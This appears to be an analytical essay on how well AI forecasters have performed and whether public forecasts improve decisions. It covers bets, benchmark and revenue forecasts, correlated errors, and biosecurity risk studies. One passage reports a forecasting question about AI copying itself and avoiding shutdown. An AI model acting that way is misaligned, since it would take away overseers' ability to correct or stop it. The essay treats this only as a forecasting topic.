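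Precise terms can also leave out what people meant to argue about. Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) bet $5,000 against $25,000 on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, which implies a one-in-six probability of a crash. They defined a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. Both AI companies have earned far too much for two of these events to happen. The definition is easy to check, but a halving of share prices would not have counted as a crash.

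Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is more ambitious and is still running. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters;
- do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies;
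- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- write Pulitzer-calibre books;
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
- convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

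If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage must be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. Marcus could accept the bet while thinking he would probably lose, so the two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They have also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins. Because the result changes only who picks the charity, the odds are weaker evidence of Brundage's beliefs than they seem.

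A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide, and it has wide discretion. AI gets credit for a task if it could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. Mathematicians soon pointed out problems with the last task, and an amendment now requires success on each of 20 papers that build on mathematics already in computer-checked libraries.

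Shortly after the bet began, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. But they gave a 99% chance that AI would do one of the easier tasks, reliably answering questions about novels, before 2030. Marcus later predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor marked him correct, and thought that AI could perhaps do the reading task.

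Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the last task look much easier than it did. The judges could also have to decide whether such a proof is a Nobel-calibre discovery made "with little or no human involvement", given that a mathematician guided the approach, and their ruling could settle the bet. Brundage needs AI to complete eight of the ten tasks, including at least one of the three that require prize-calibre work. Marcus could therefore win even if AI followed films, wrote reliable legal briefs and turned research papers into checked proofs, as long as its novels, screenplays and discoveries fell short of prize calibre.

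## How the records compare, and what a fair comparison needs

Few people have tried to rank AI forecasters of different kinds against one another. Todd did so in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months.

| Forecasters | Todd's verdict |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters and the general public | Underestimated progress the most |
| AI experts | Better, but still too slow |
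| Todd himself | Better than most, but too slow |
| *AI 2027* | Among the most accurate, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace |
| Company leaders | Slightly too fast |

Much of his evidence on experts, superforecasters and the public comes from LEAP, where he is a panellist. He also cites researchers who expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a Millennium-type problem. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

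His main finding about benchmarks is hard to dispute because a record score that has passed a forecast can't fall back below it. The order of the groups is much less certain.

### Testing the ranking

The comparison between experts and superforecasters is the fairest in the table because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. The results are mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did in the 2022 tournament. But by spring 2026, the median superforecaster in the institute's survey expected eight-hour time horizons two years sooner than the median expert did. Time horizons have grown so fast since then that both groups' dates look too late, though the superforecasters' date will probably be closer.

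Company leaders didn't answer LEAP's questions, so Todd judged them by their public statements. His rule is that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. Eric Schmidt's forecast fits this rule well. In July 2025 he thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 14 months later. But *2025 in AI predictions* also quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who expected AI to do any job on a screen "better, faster, and cheaper by next year". Even the AI Futures Project gives only a 35% to 65% chance that AI will reach this level before 2028. Neither man runs one of the leading AI companies, so whether "leaders" were slightly or wildly too optimistic depends partly on who is counted as a leader.

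The rule is also nearly useless for longer forecasts. If results take one to three times as long as promised, Amodei's forecast of two to four years for AI that matches Nobel Prize winners becomes two to twelve years.

Todd's grades for himself also need some care. He counts three of his five LEAP forecasts as within his intervals, but two of those three are for the end of 2026 and were still open when he wrote. He forecast an 80% time horizon of 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and thought this was on track. At METR's latest growth rate, the horizon will be about 14 hours at the end of the year, which is above his range. He also forecast $225 billion of annualised revenue for the frontier companies, which he concedes may be too high.

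He also has a stake in the answer. Critics had accused him of falling for hype in his March 2025 article on human-level AI, and a finding that AI was underestimated vindicates the article. But he calls his own estimate of a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027 "woefully off", and he acknowledges that several of his figures in the article were too slow.

The choice of 18 months matters more than any of this. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Such progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with the historical 210, but there had been no very large jumps. Someone ranking forecasters that summer could have concluded that the boldest ones had overestimated the pace of progress.

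Researchers' forecasts looked good over another period. Alexander wrote in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that only the 352 researchers in the 2016 survey had foreseen the recent boom in AI. Eight years after that survey, AI researchers gave the date as 2054.

### Why records are hard to compare

Forecasters can score well on some questions by predicting that nothing will happen. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. A decade there has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of passing without one, and if it does, people who said 0% will have a better record than people who correctly said 2%. Forecasters who predict that AI won't change employment this year have the same advantage, and they may have excellent records until a year when it does.

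A single unusual question can also change a ranking a lot. In Metaculus's first bot contest, one bot ranked 40th among the bots but first when compared directly with the professional forecasters. This was partly because the bot had given a 1% chance to the eventual winner of a K-pop award. The professionals hadn't answered that question, so it counted only in the ranking among bots.

Neither people's memories nor the AI Forecast Ledger gives a fair sample of what forecasters said at the time. People remember Schmidt's forecast about mathematicians because it came true, and they quote Mostaque's less often. The Ledger collects the most attention-grabbing claims, which are mostly wrong.

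Forecasts made at different times are easy to misread when they cover periods of different lengths. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. That forecast covered about half a year, so it is equivalent to roughly 10% a year. Todd's earlier 7% covered perhaps two years, or 3% to 4% a year. The 2026 forecasters were therefore more optimistic than Todd, as they should have been with later information.

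Chief executives also push back their forecast dates as time passes. In spring 2025 a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a version of Todd's article, pointed out that Amodei had said 20 months earlier that something like human-level AI was two to three years away. In March 2025 his estimate was two to four years. His record therefore looks better if a grader scores the later statement instead of the earlier one. The commenter thought readers should treat company leaders' forecasts as weak evidence and look to outside experts and superforecasters, but if Todd is right, this was poor advice for the next 18 months.

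Vague wording gives graders even more freedom. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a statement that "true AGI that will automate work" is at least 18 months away. Graders can't score it without a definition of "true", and it can only be proved wrong if such AGI arrives within 18 months. Careful organisations make mistakes too. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, which had reported an expected share of votes as a probability.

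The label "superforecasters" can mislead, because a judgement about them applies only to the ones an organiser recruited. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* contrasts Samotsvety, whose forecasters expected AI to transform technology relatively soon, with the more sceptical superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Both groups had strong short-term records.

Comparisons made before the deadlines have a built-in tilt as well. Metaculus imagines a ten-year contest with 100 questions of the form "Will this happen before 2034?", each with a 20% chance of a "yes" spread evenly over the decade. A perfect forecaster says 20% every time and an over-optimistic one says 50%. After a year about two events have happened, and no question can have resolved "no":

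| Average Brier score | Forecaster who says 20% | Forecaster who says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| After one year, resolved questions only | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| After ten years, all questions | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The optimist leads for nine years and then loses, so Metaculus suggests leaving early results off a leaderboard until the questions' scheduled resolution dates. Todd graded himself on five LEAP forecasts, but only the one about AI-assisted work had reached its date.

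### One speed behind many results

Forecasts about FrontierMath, programming benchmarks, time horizons and open mathematics problems all turned out too low in 2026. If AI progress sped up for one underlying reason, these errors are closer to one mistake than to four. Metaculus has an example from medicine, a set of questions on whether each of 15 countries would confirm a case of a particular strain of mpox by the end of 2024. Most of the answers would be "yes" if the virus spread and "no" if it didn't, so getting all 15 right is much weaker evidence of skill than getting 15 unrelated questions right.

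There is a standard way to estimate how much less. Let r be the correlation between the errors on any two questions, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average of n unrelated errors, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/n. Correlation between them raises this to

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective sample size is the number of unrelated questions whose average would have the same variance:

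Effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 individual predictions from *AI 2027* for 2025. If the correlation between the errors was 0.5, those 15 carried the information of 15/(1 + 14 × 0.5), or about two. Other correlations give these results:

| Correlation | 15 predictions | 100 predictions | Most that any number can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 100 | No limit |
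| 0.1 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the forecast errors on every pair of benchmarks have correlation r, then any number of benchmarks gives at most as much evidence as 1/r independent questions. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two, and adding 85 benchmarks to the first 15 provides almost no more evidence. Adding questions about other subjects or other years helps much more, because their errors are less closely related.

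Long runs of misses in the same direction are much more likely when forecast errors are correlated. Suppose a forecaster has no bias, so each result is equally likely to land above or below her median. If 15 questions are unrelated, the chance that all 15 results land above her medians is 1 in 32,768. Now suppose each error is the sum of two independent draws from the same bell curve, centered on zero. One draw is specific to the question and the other is shared by all 15, which makes the correlation between errors 0.5. All 15 results land above her medians only if the shared draw, with its sign reversed, is lower than every question-specific draw. Each of these 16 numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 16, and the same run of misses is much weaker evidence of bias.

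Nobody seems to have measured r for AI forecasts, and 0.5 is only a plausible figure for benchmarks. The value of r is probably lower for the *AI 2027* list, which mixed abilities with revenue and computing power. Metaculus admits that its adjustments for related questions are partly subjective, but argues that they are better than treating every question as independent, as most people do.

Rankings are also less reliable when the outcomes of different questions are correlated. If one forecaster expects faster progress than another on every question, she will usually beat him on most of them in a fast year and lose on most of them in a slow one. Todd's table, made after a period of very fast progress, more or less ranks groups by how fast they expected AI to move. It is useful evidence about that period, but much weaker evidence about who will be right in the next one.

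Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere break down, and writes that top forecasters have underestimated it every year. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem, and they could be right, partly because of correlation. "Every year" is a bit strong. The crowds of 2022 were far too low on MATH and MMLU, but Steinhardt did well in 2023, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged the median benchmark forecasts for that year pretty good. When counted by year instead of by question, the evidence points to a tendency to aim low, and none of those contests produced benchmark forecasts that were mostly far too high. The pattern is worth adjusting for, but it rests on a handful of years.

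### Benchmarks, real work and politics

Forecasts about what AI would do to the world have a more mixed record than forecasts about benchmarks.

| Subject | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | About 4% (LEAP) | 5.7% | Too low |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | Too low |
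| Effect on output and employment so far | Nothing large (most forecasters) | Nothing large | About right |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem, 2025 | 2% (AI Digest survey) | 0.625% | Too high |
| AI propaganda and persuasion by 2026 | A major political force (Kokotajlo in 2021) | Much less than he feared | Too high |

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI got them largely by taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously, even when the result sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo's 2021 story, for instance, got the size of 2024's largest training run about right, but it also predicted that the internet would split into ideological territories. Forecasters can't extend a chart to find out whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whom voters will blame for lost jobs. Nardo thinks such questions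 increasingly determine how AI will go, and that an excellent technical record is therefore becoming less useful.

That seems right, though the evidence on politics is thin because Nardo's examples come from two scenarios that share an author. Revenue also doesn't fit neatly. It depends on what customers do, but it has followed a steep trend, and forecasters have mostly underestimated it, as they did benchmarks.

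Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and disputes the finding about capabilities. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The time horizon on the original *AI 2027* path was more than 110 times each company's figure. Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks could therefore have greatly overestimated it on the kind of work the benchmarks are supposed to represent.

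A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the internal horizon grew at METR's latest rate, it would close that gap in a year and a half, but Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. This comparison is a little unfair to *AI 2027*, which forecast METR's measure, since nobody had the internal one in 2025. It works better as a warning about Todd's conclusion, because most of the forecasts he graded as too slow were about tests. An assessor who had chosen messy office work as the outcome might have ranked the groups in nearly the opposite order.

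### Attempts at a better record

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows 15 forecasters, most of them named individuals, from about 2023 to April 2026. It charts each one's median date, with a rough confidence interval, for AI that does most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of the dates moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved later, including Amodei's, Kokotajlo's, Lifland's and the Metaculus community's, and only Todd's moved earlier. From January to April 2026 everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

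The chart makes it harder for anyone to claim later that they had always expected a certain year. Readers can't yet use it to judge accuracy, because the event hasn't happened. FutureSearch acknowledges that the shared definition only loosely fits some of the people included, and it rounds the dates of forecasts to four points in time. FutureSearch also sells forecasting software and appears on its own chart. The 15 dates moving together are not 15 separate pieces of evidence, because these people read the same results and often read one another's work.

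The Forecasting Research Institute is using LEAP to look for the individuals who forecast AI best, because its typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. LEAP suits this better than FutureSearch's chart because its panellists answer identically worded questions, some of which resolve within a year or two.

The institute may identify forecasters who were merely lucky. Metaculus points out that if 100 people each toss a fair coin five times, about three of them will get five heads. LEAP has 339 experts, so about 11 would get five even-odds questions right by guessing. Correlated questions make this worse, because people who always expect fast progress will do well on many questions at once in a year when progress is fast. The institute could choose its top forecasters on one batch of questions and test them on a later one, much as Metaculus selects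 its bots. The most informative test would be a period of slower progress. The institute has also had trouble finding experts who expect AI to transform the world soon, and plans to recruit more of them, since comparing two views requires people from each side.

For a fair comparison later, forecasters should all answer the same questions in the same week, including company leaders if they can be persuaded. Assessors should score them only on questions they all answered. The questions should cover employment, public opinion and messy real-world work as well as benchmarks. Each forecast needs a date, and every revision should stay on the record and count towards the score for as long as it was the forecaster's current answer.

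The baseline also has to be chosen before the outcome is known. At the start of 2026, the longest measured 50% time horizon was 4.8 hours. By the end of the year it would reach 16 hours if it doubled every 210 days, the historical rate in Greenblatt's post, or 31 hours if it doubled every 135 days, the rate he gave for 2025. Cotra forecast 24 hours. If the final figure is 30, her forecast will be more accurate than the slower trend and much less accurate than the faster one, so a grader who chooses the baseline in December could determine whether she beat it.

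Someone who made no forecast should judge the outcomes on the scheduled dates, and the record should keep the forecasters' reasons next to their numbers. Todd explains that his early forecasts were often halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Without that explanation, a reader in 2030 might interpret his numbers as doubts about AI, when he was mostly unsure which trend to extend.

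## Whether public forecasts improve debate and decisions

A fair ranking of forecasters is useful only if people act on it. In spring 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, argued that hardly anyone does. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026), he estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, had spent close to $100 million on forecasting. He credited their spending on other causes with getting hens out of cages and saving about 200,000 people from dying of malaria, but he knew of no case where a forecast had led to "demonstrably better decisions".

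Abramovitch thinks the donors started with a tool and looked for problems it might solve. He reasons that if forecasts were useful, most of the money would pay for forecasts on important questions, but it has gone to platforms and software. He suspects that forecasting survives because it is an enjoyable game that feels like work. He had made tens of thousands of dollars on prediction markets and would gain status if people valued forecasting more, so he was arguing against his own interest.

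Abramovitch's total is rough, since the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, told him it had never received the millions he listed for it. But the sums are clearly large. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted $15.9 million through its Forecasting Fund in 2025. It closed the fund in March 2026 but still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, so the closure is only weak evidence that it agrees with him.

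### The reply from the Forecasting Research Institute

Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, answered in the comments. His public examples were a funding call for better AI benchmarks and citations in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and reports from RAND. He also said that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models, advised senior US national security officials and helped government agencies with research, but that he could not share most of the details.

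The citations show that people read the institute's work, but not that it led anyone to make better decisions. The confidential cases may be stronger, and Rosenberg says the institute's funders have seen them, but nobody else can check them. He disclosed his position at the start. Abramovitch replied that it is hard to convince someone of something their job depends on not believing.

Forecasts that influence decisions could also do harm. One commenter worried that if superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI far too low, a company that listened to them might adopt weaker safeguards. The institute answered that its work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That is somewhat reassuring, though both groups could be wrong.

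Rosenberg's criticisms of his own field are more persuasive because he has no reason to exaggerate them. He said that the institute has not yet identified the AI forecasters whom decision-makers should trust, and that forecasts work best alongside detailed research on the same subject, which often doesn't exist. He wrote that the impact so far was "far from the dream" he had long had for it.

He would compare the institute with think tanks and with data publishers such as Epoch AI, whose benefits are also diffuse and hard to measure. The comparison seems fair, but the difficulty of measuring benefits also makes failure hard to detect. Lehmann, a commenter who disagreed that forecasting is overrated, still wanted a rigorous review of the funding. Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform for predicting research results, is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions,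 which, if done well, would be more useful evidence than another list of citations.

### Why officials ignore forecasts

The Swift Centre's director, who used to advise ministers at the UK Treasury, thinks forecasters spend too much effort on accuracy. In his experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to think about, so forecasters give them precise probabilities for questions they never asked. Some ministers he worked with couldn't read a graph properly. A minister's office would probably send back a memo as too technical if it contained a bare percentage.

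He thinks the real benefit comes when two people in a meeting discover that their probabilities are 40 points apart, a disagreement that words like "likely" would have hidden. He has a business interest in this diagnosis, since he sells this kind of help and has struggled to get funding for it while donors paid for platforms.

A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reached a similar view, and he does not sell workshops. He knows of no important institution that would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one. While investigating a grant to a security think tank, he found that almost everyone he interviewed valued the process of forecasting more than the forecasts themselves. The process made people choose useful questions, break down their reasoning and expose disagreements.

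If they are right, a Brier score leaves out much of what makes forecasting useful. Accuracy still matters, because two officials who forecast 20% and 60% know that they disagree but need some record of past accuracy to decide whose number to use.

fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* warns that more accurate predictions need not improve policy, because policymakers often ignore them. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on the same problem, complains that forecasters have responded to low demand by making their product more complicated. At a conference in June 2026, which Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) describes, Karger said researchers should start with questions policymakers care about instead of starting with the academic literature. Tetlock blamed incentives. High-status experts gain little from giving numbers, he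 said, since "the best they can do is tie".

### From a tournament to $25 million in grants

The best-documented effect of an AI forecast on a decision comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Open Philanthropy cited the tournament in a November 2023 call for proposals, largely drafted by Cotra, as evidence that existing benchmarks could not settle disputes about AI's impact. The call sought benchmarks that would measure whether AI agents could do consequential real-world tasks, and Open Philanthropy had made $25 million in grants by the following July.

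Open Philanthropy noted that the most worried third of participants gave a median 7.5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best scores in 2030 to be about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU, so higher scores on those benchmarks were unlikely to show which group was right about the risk.

Both groups' benchmark forecasts were much too low. By the time of the call, about seven years before the forecast date, GPT-4 had come within three points of each forecast. But Open Philanthropy's argument depended only on the two sides agreeing, so the tournament was useful here despite its poor forecasts.

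Rosenberg says he was told that the tournament helped prompt the call. It was only one of several reasons, and the call also quotes researchers' complaints about existing benchmarks. Open Philanthropy had close ties to the institute, since it funded the institute's follow-up project and Karger commented on a draft of the call.

It is also unclear whether the new benchmarks have brought the two sides closer, as Open Philanthropy hoped. Open Philanthropy was somewhat encouraged by the follow-up project's best crux, the question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, because worried participants put the chance of a "yes" at 28.3%, far higher than the sceptics did. But participants expected even that answer to narrow their disagreement about catastrophe only slightly, so a very good test of the ability might change few minds.

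### Forecasting biological risk

Officials choosing between policies need to know what would happen under each one, which conditional forecasts try to estimate. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported such forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, deliberately or by accident. They then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical AI abilities and for several safeguards.

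| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and stop users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, and governments would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

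The second and third rows are hard to reconcile, because AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza sounds more dangerous than AI that does well on a test. Perhaps the experts took a high test score as a sign that AI could help with worse viruses. The figures may also be imprecise.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, o3 scored 43.8% on the full test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to fit their specialities.

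The condition had come true, so anyone who trusted the conditional forecast should have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. Later that year the institute surveyed a second panel of 77 people, and their median was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the second panel was a different group and its question also counted epidemics that caused $1 trillion in damage, but it suggests that people may react more strongly to an imagined test result than to a real one.

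The second panel also predicted the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the share who completed all three:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
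|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025. Still, the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. After they learned the result, their median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six of them lowered their forecasts and nine raised them.

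Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. A company that tightens its safeguards when AI passes the test will act much earlier than one that waits for the trial to show that AI helps beginners. The two studies help by showing how different those triggers are, but they don't show which is better.

Conditional forecasts have another weakness as a guide to policy. Governments might require DNA screening because of a near-disaster, so the risk could be high while screening was in force even if screening reduced it. The first panel was supposed to take the safeguards as given, but it is hard to know whether its members all imagined the same circumstances.

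### What forecasting does to forecasters

Public tournaments might also improve debate by changing participants' attitudes. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) illustrates the usual style of argument with claims that Donald Trump will start a ruinous trade war or that he will save factory workers from disaster. Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes thought people might become less extreme if they had to turn such claims into probabilities and then saw the outcomes.

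In a two-year tournament on US domestic events, people who actively forecast had more moderate political attitudes than people who didn't, and thought their opponents were more moderate too, according to Good Judgment's summary of a paper on the tournament. In *Why good forecasters become better people*, Harford (2018) took this as a sign that forecasting improves character. It may, but moderate people may also be more likely to enjoy forecasting and keep doing it for two years. In the 2022 tournament, four months of forecasting and argument barely changed participants' views on AI risk.

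The value of forecasts also depends on what forecasters are held accountable for. In an experiment published in 2017, Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy made more accurate forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over ten months. But accountability for reasoning led people to share more useful knowledge, which helped others forecast. Public debate needs both kinds of accountability, because readers have to learn from an argument before they know whether its conclusion was right.

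Forecasters' written reasons also give some evidence of their skill. In 2022, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasters' explanations by computer and found that the best forecasters wrote more about opposing considerations and compared events with more classes of similar cases. This is a tendency across many people, so a balanced explanation doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

In a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. If AI beat human researchers on month-long projects by 2027, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, so that result would remove most of the disagreement between the groups.

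They disagreed much more about the consequences. The experts gave a median of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed threefold acceleration. Their explanations suggest one reason. Most of the experts took such acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. The two groups were therefore partly answering different questions, which readers could not have learned from the numbers alone.

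Publishing the details has helped people correct other errors. Reviewers found which input had been wrong in Cotra's biological anchors forecast, and Bouchard got the institute to correct its description of a LEAP question. These corrections were small but real improvements in debate, and neither required anyone to make a better decision.

### Probabilities without precedents

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that some forecasts make debate worse. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rest on judgement, they say, because there are no similar past cases or well-tested theory to derive them from. A good record of forecasting elections or wars doesn't show that a person's judgement is reliable for an event like this. Stating that judgement as "5%" makes speculation look like measurement. Narayanan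 and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Survey evidence supports critics who doubt the precision of these forecasts. The median estimate of extinction risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's work varied greatly depending on whether people answered in percentages or in odds. If a government set its budget in proportion to such an estimate, the amount would depend mostly on the answer format.

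Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities complement scenarios and verbal predictions and let people track who is accurate about AI progress. Hickman worked at Metaculus, which depends on people finding probabilities useful. Her argument holds for forecasts of benchmarks and revenue but is much weaker for forecasts of extinction by 2100, since the 2022 tournament showed no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

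A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can defend an estimate of 5%, nobody can confidently call the risk negligible either. A government that does nothing is also acting on a guess, and leaving the guess unstated doesn't make it more reliable.

Some conclusions depend less on the exact numbers than others. In the biological-risk study, AI raised the median expert's estimate by 0.95 percentage points in the influenza scenario, and safeguards removed 0.85 of those points, or about 89%. That share would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high, but the expected deaths prevented in 2028 would fall from at least 850 to at least 85. The forecasts are therefore better evidence that these safeguards would work than of how much to spend on them.

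### *AI 2027* and its readers

A detailed story may have more influence than a probability estimate. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

Vance's remarks show that he read *AI 2027*, but not that it changed his mind or influenced a decision. One of the scenario's endings is about a race with China that goes terribly wrong, which could have shaped his answer. But he had already told a summit in Paris that February, two months before the scenario came out, that worrying about safety would not win the AI future.

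A vivid scenario can also make readers neglect likelier futures. *AI 2027* gives one American company a much longer lead than its authors later found, so an official who relied on it would have planned for a single dominant company when the race was closer. But a scenario can make people consider a possibility they had never thought about. In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Lifland wrote that he is more excited about scenario work than about tournaments, because most of its value comes from new ways of thinking about AI rather than particular numbers. Publishing several quite different scenarios would keep that benefit and make it harder for any one of them to dominate readers' thinking.

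Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody is warned, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precautions to reduce the risk by 0.75 points. If p is the published forecast, the resulting risk is

40% − 0.75p

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 40% risk, and people respond with precautions that lower it to 10%. Publishing the forecast has made it inaccurate. If the reduction in risk is proportional to the published number, only a forecast of about 23% would match the resulting risk, but publishing it would leave the risk more than twice as high as publishing 40% would. In this case the most accurate forecast is not the most useful one. She can avoid the conflict by publishing two conditional forecasts, one of 40% if nobody takes precautions and one of 10% if people do.

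Forecasts of rapid progress can be self-fulfilling. If investors and engineers believe that powerful AI is close, they may put in the money and work that bring it closer, and if officials believe a rival is racing, they may start racing too. Rosenberg notes that people choose careers partly on the basis of AI forecasts, and that Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre informs much of Anthropic's work. No one knows how large this effect has been, because AI companies had strong commercial reasons to hurry anyway. Before its benchmark call, Open Philanthropy considered the related danger that better tests might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and decided that the benefits outweighed it.

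Abramovitch expects *AI 2027* to turn out badly wrong, even if its events get twice as long to happen, and fears that people who worry about AI safety will then look like the boy who cried wolf. Lifland replied that he was "quite worried" about this too, but guessed that many readers would still give the authors some credit if a milestone due in 2027 came in 2030. He said that readers so far had mostly asked whether events were closer to the scenario than to what they had expected, but conceded that they might not be as forgiving of a larger miss.

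*Forecasting tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock and colleagues, lists "it will happen eventually" and "it almost happened" among the standard excuses for failed forecasts. The revised *AI 2027* forecast at least puts a number on the delay, which others can check. It is still unknown whether missed dates have made politicians take AI risk less seriously. A survey of officials who read the scenario would be a better test than the reactions of people who already follow the subject.

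Fear of looking foolish can also make forecasts less honest. An expert can say that something "might happen", which Tetlock and colleagues note can mean anything from 10% to 90%, or stay close to the consensus so that others share any mistake. A good record may strengthen this temptation. Lifland has seen people cite Greenblatt's second place and Cotra's third in the 2025 forecasting survey as reasons to listen to them, and thinks those people may be reading too much into so few questions. Cotra felt a similar pressure when she revised her dates in 2022. Anonymous surveys remove most of that pressure, but they also prevent forecasters from building a public record.
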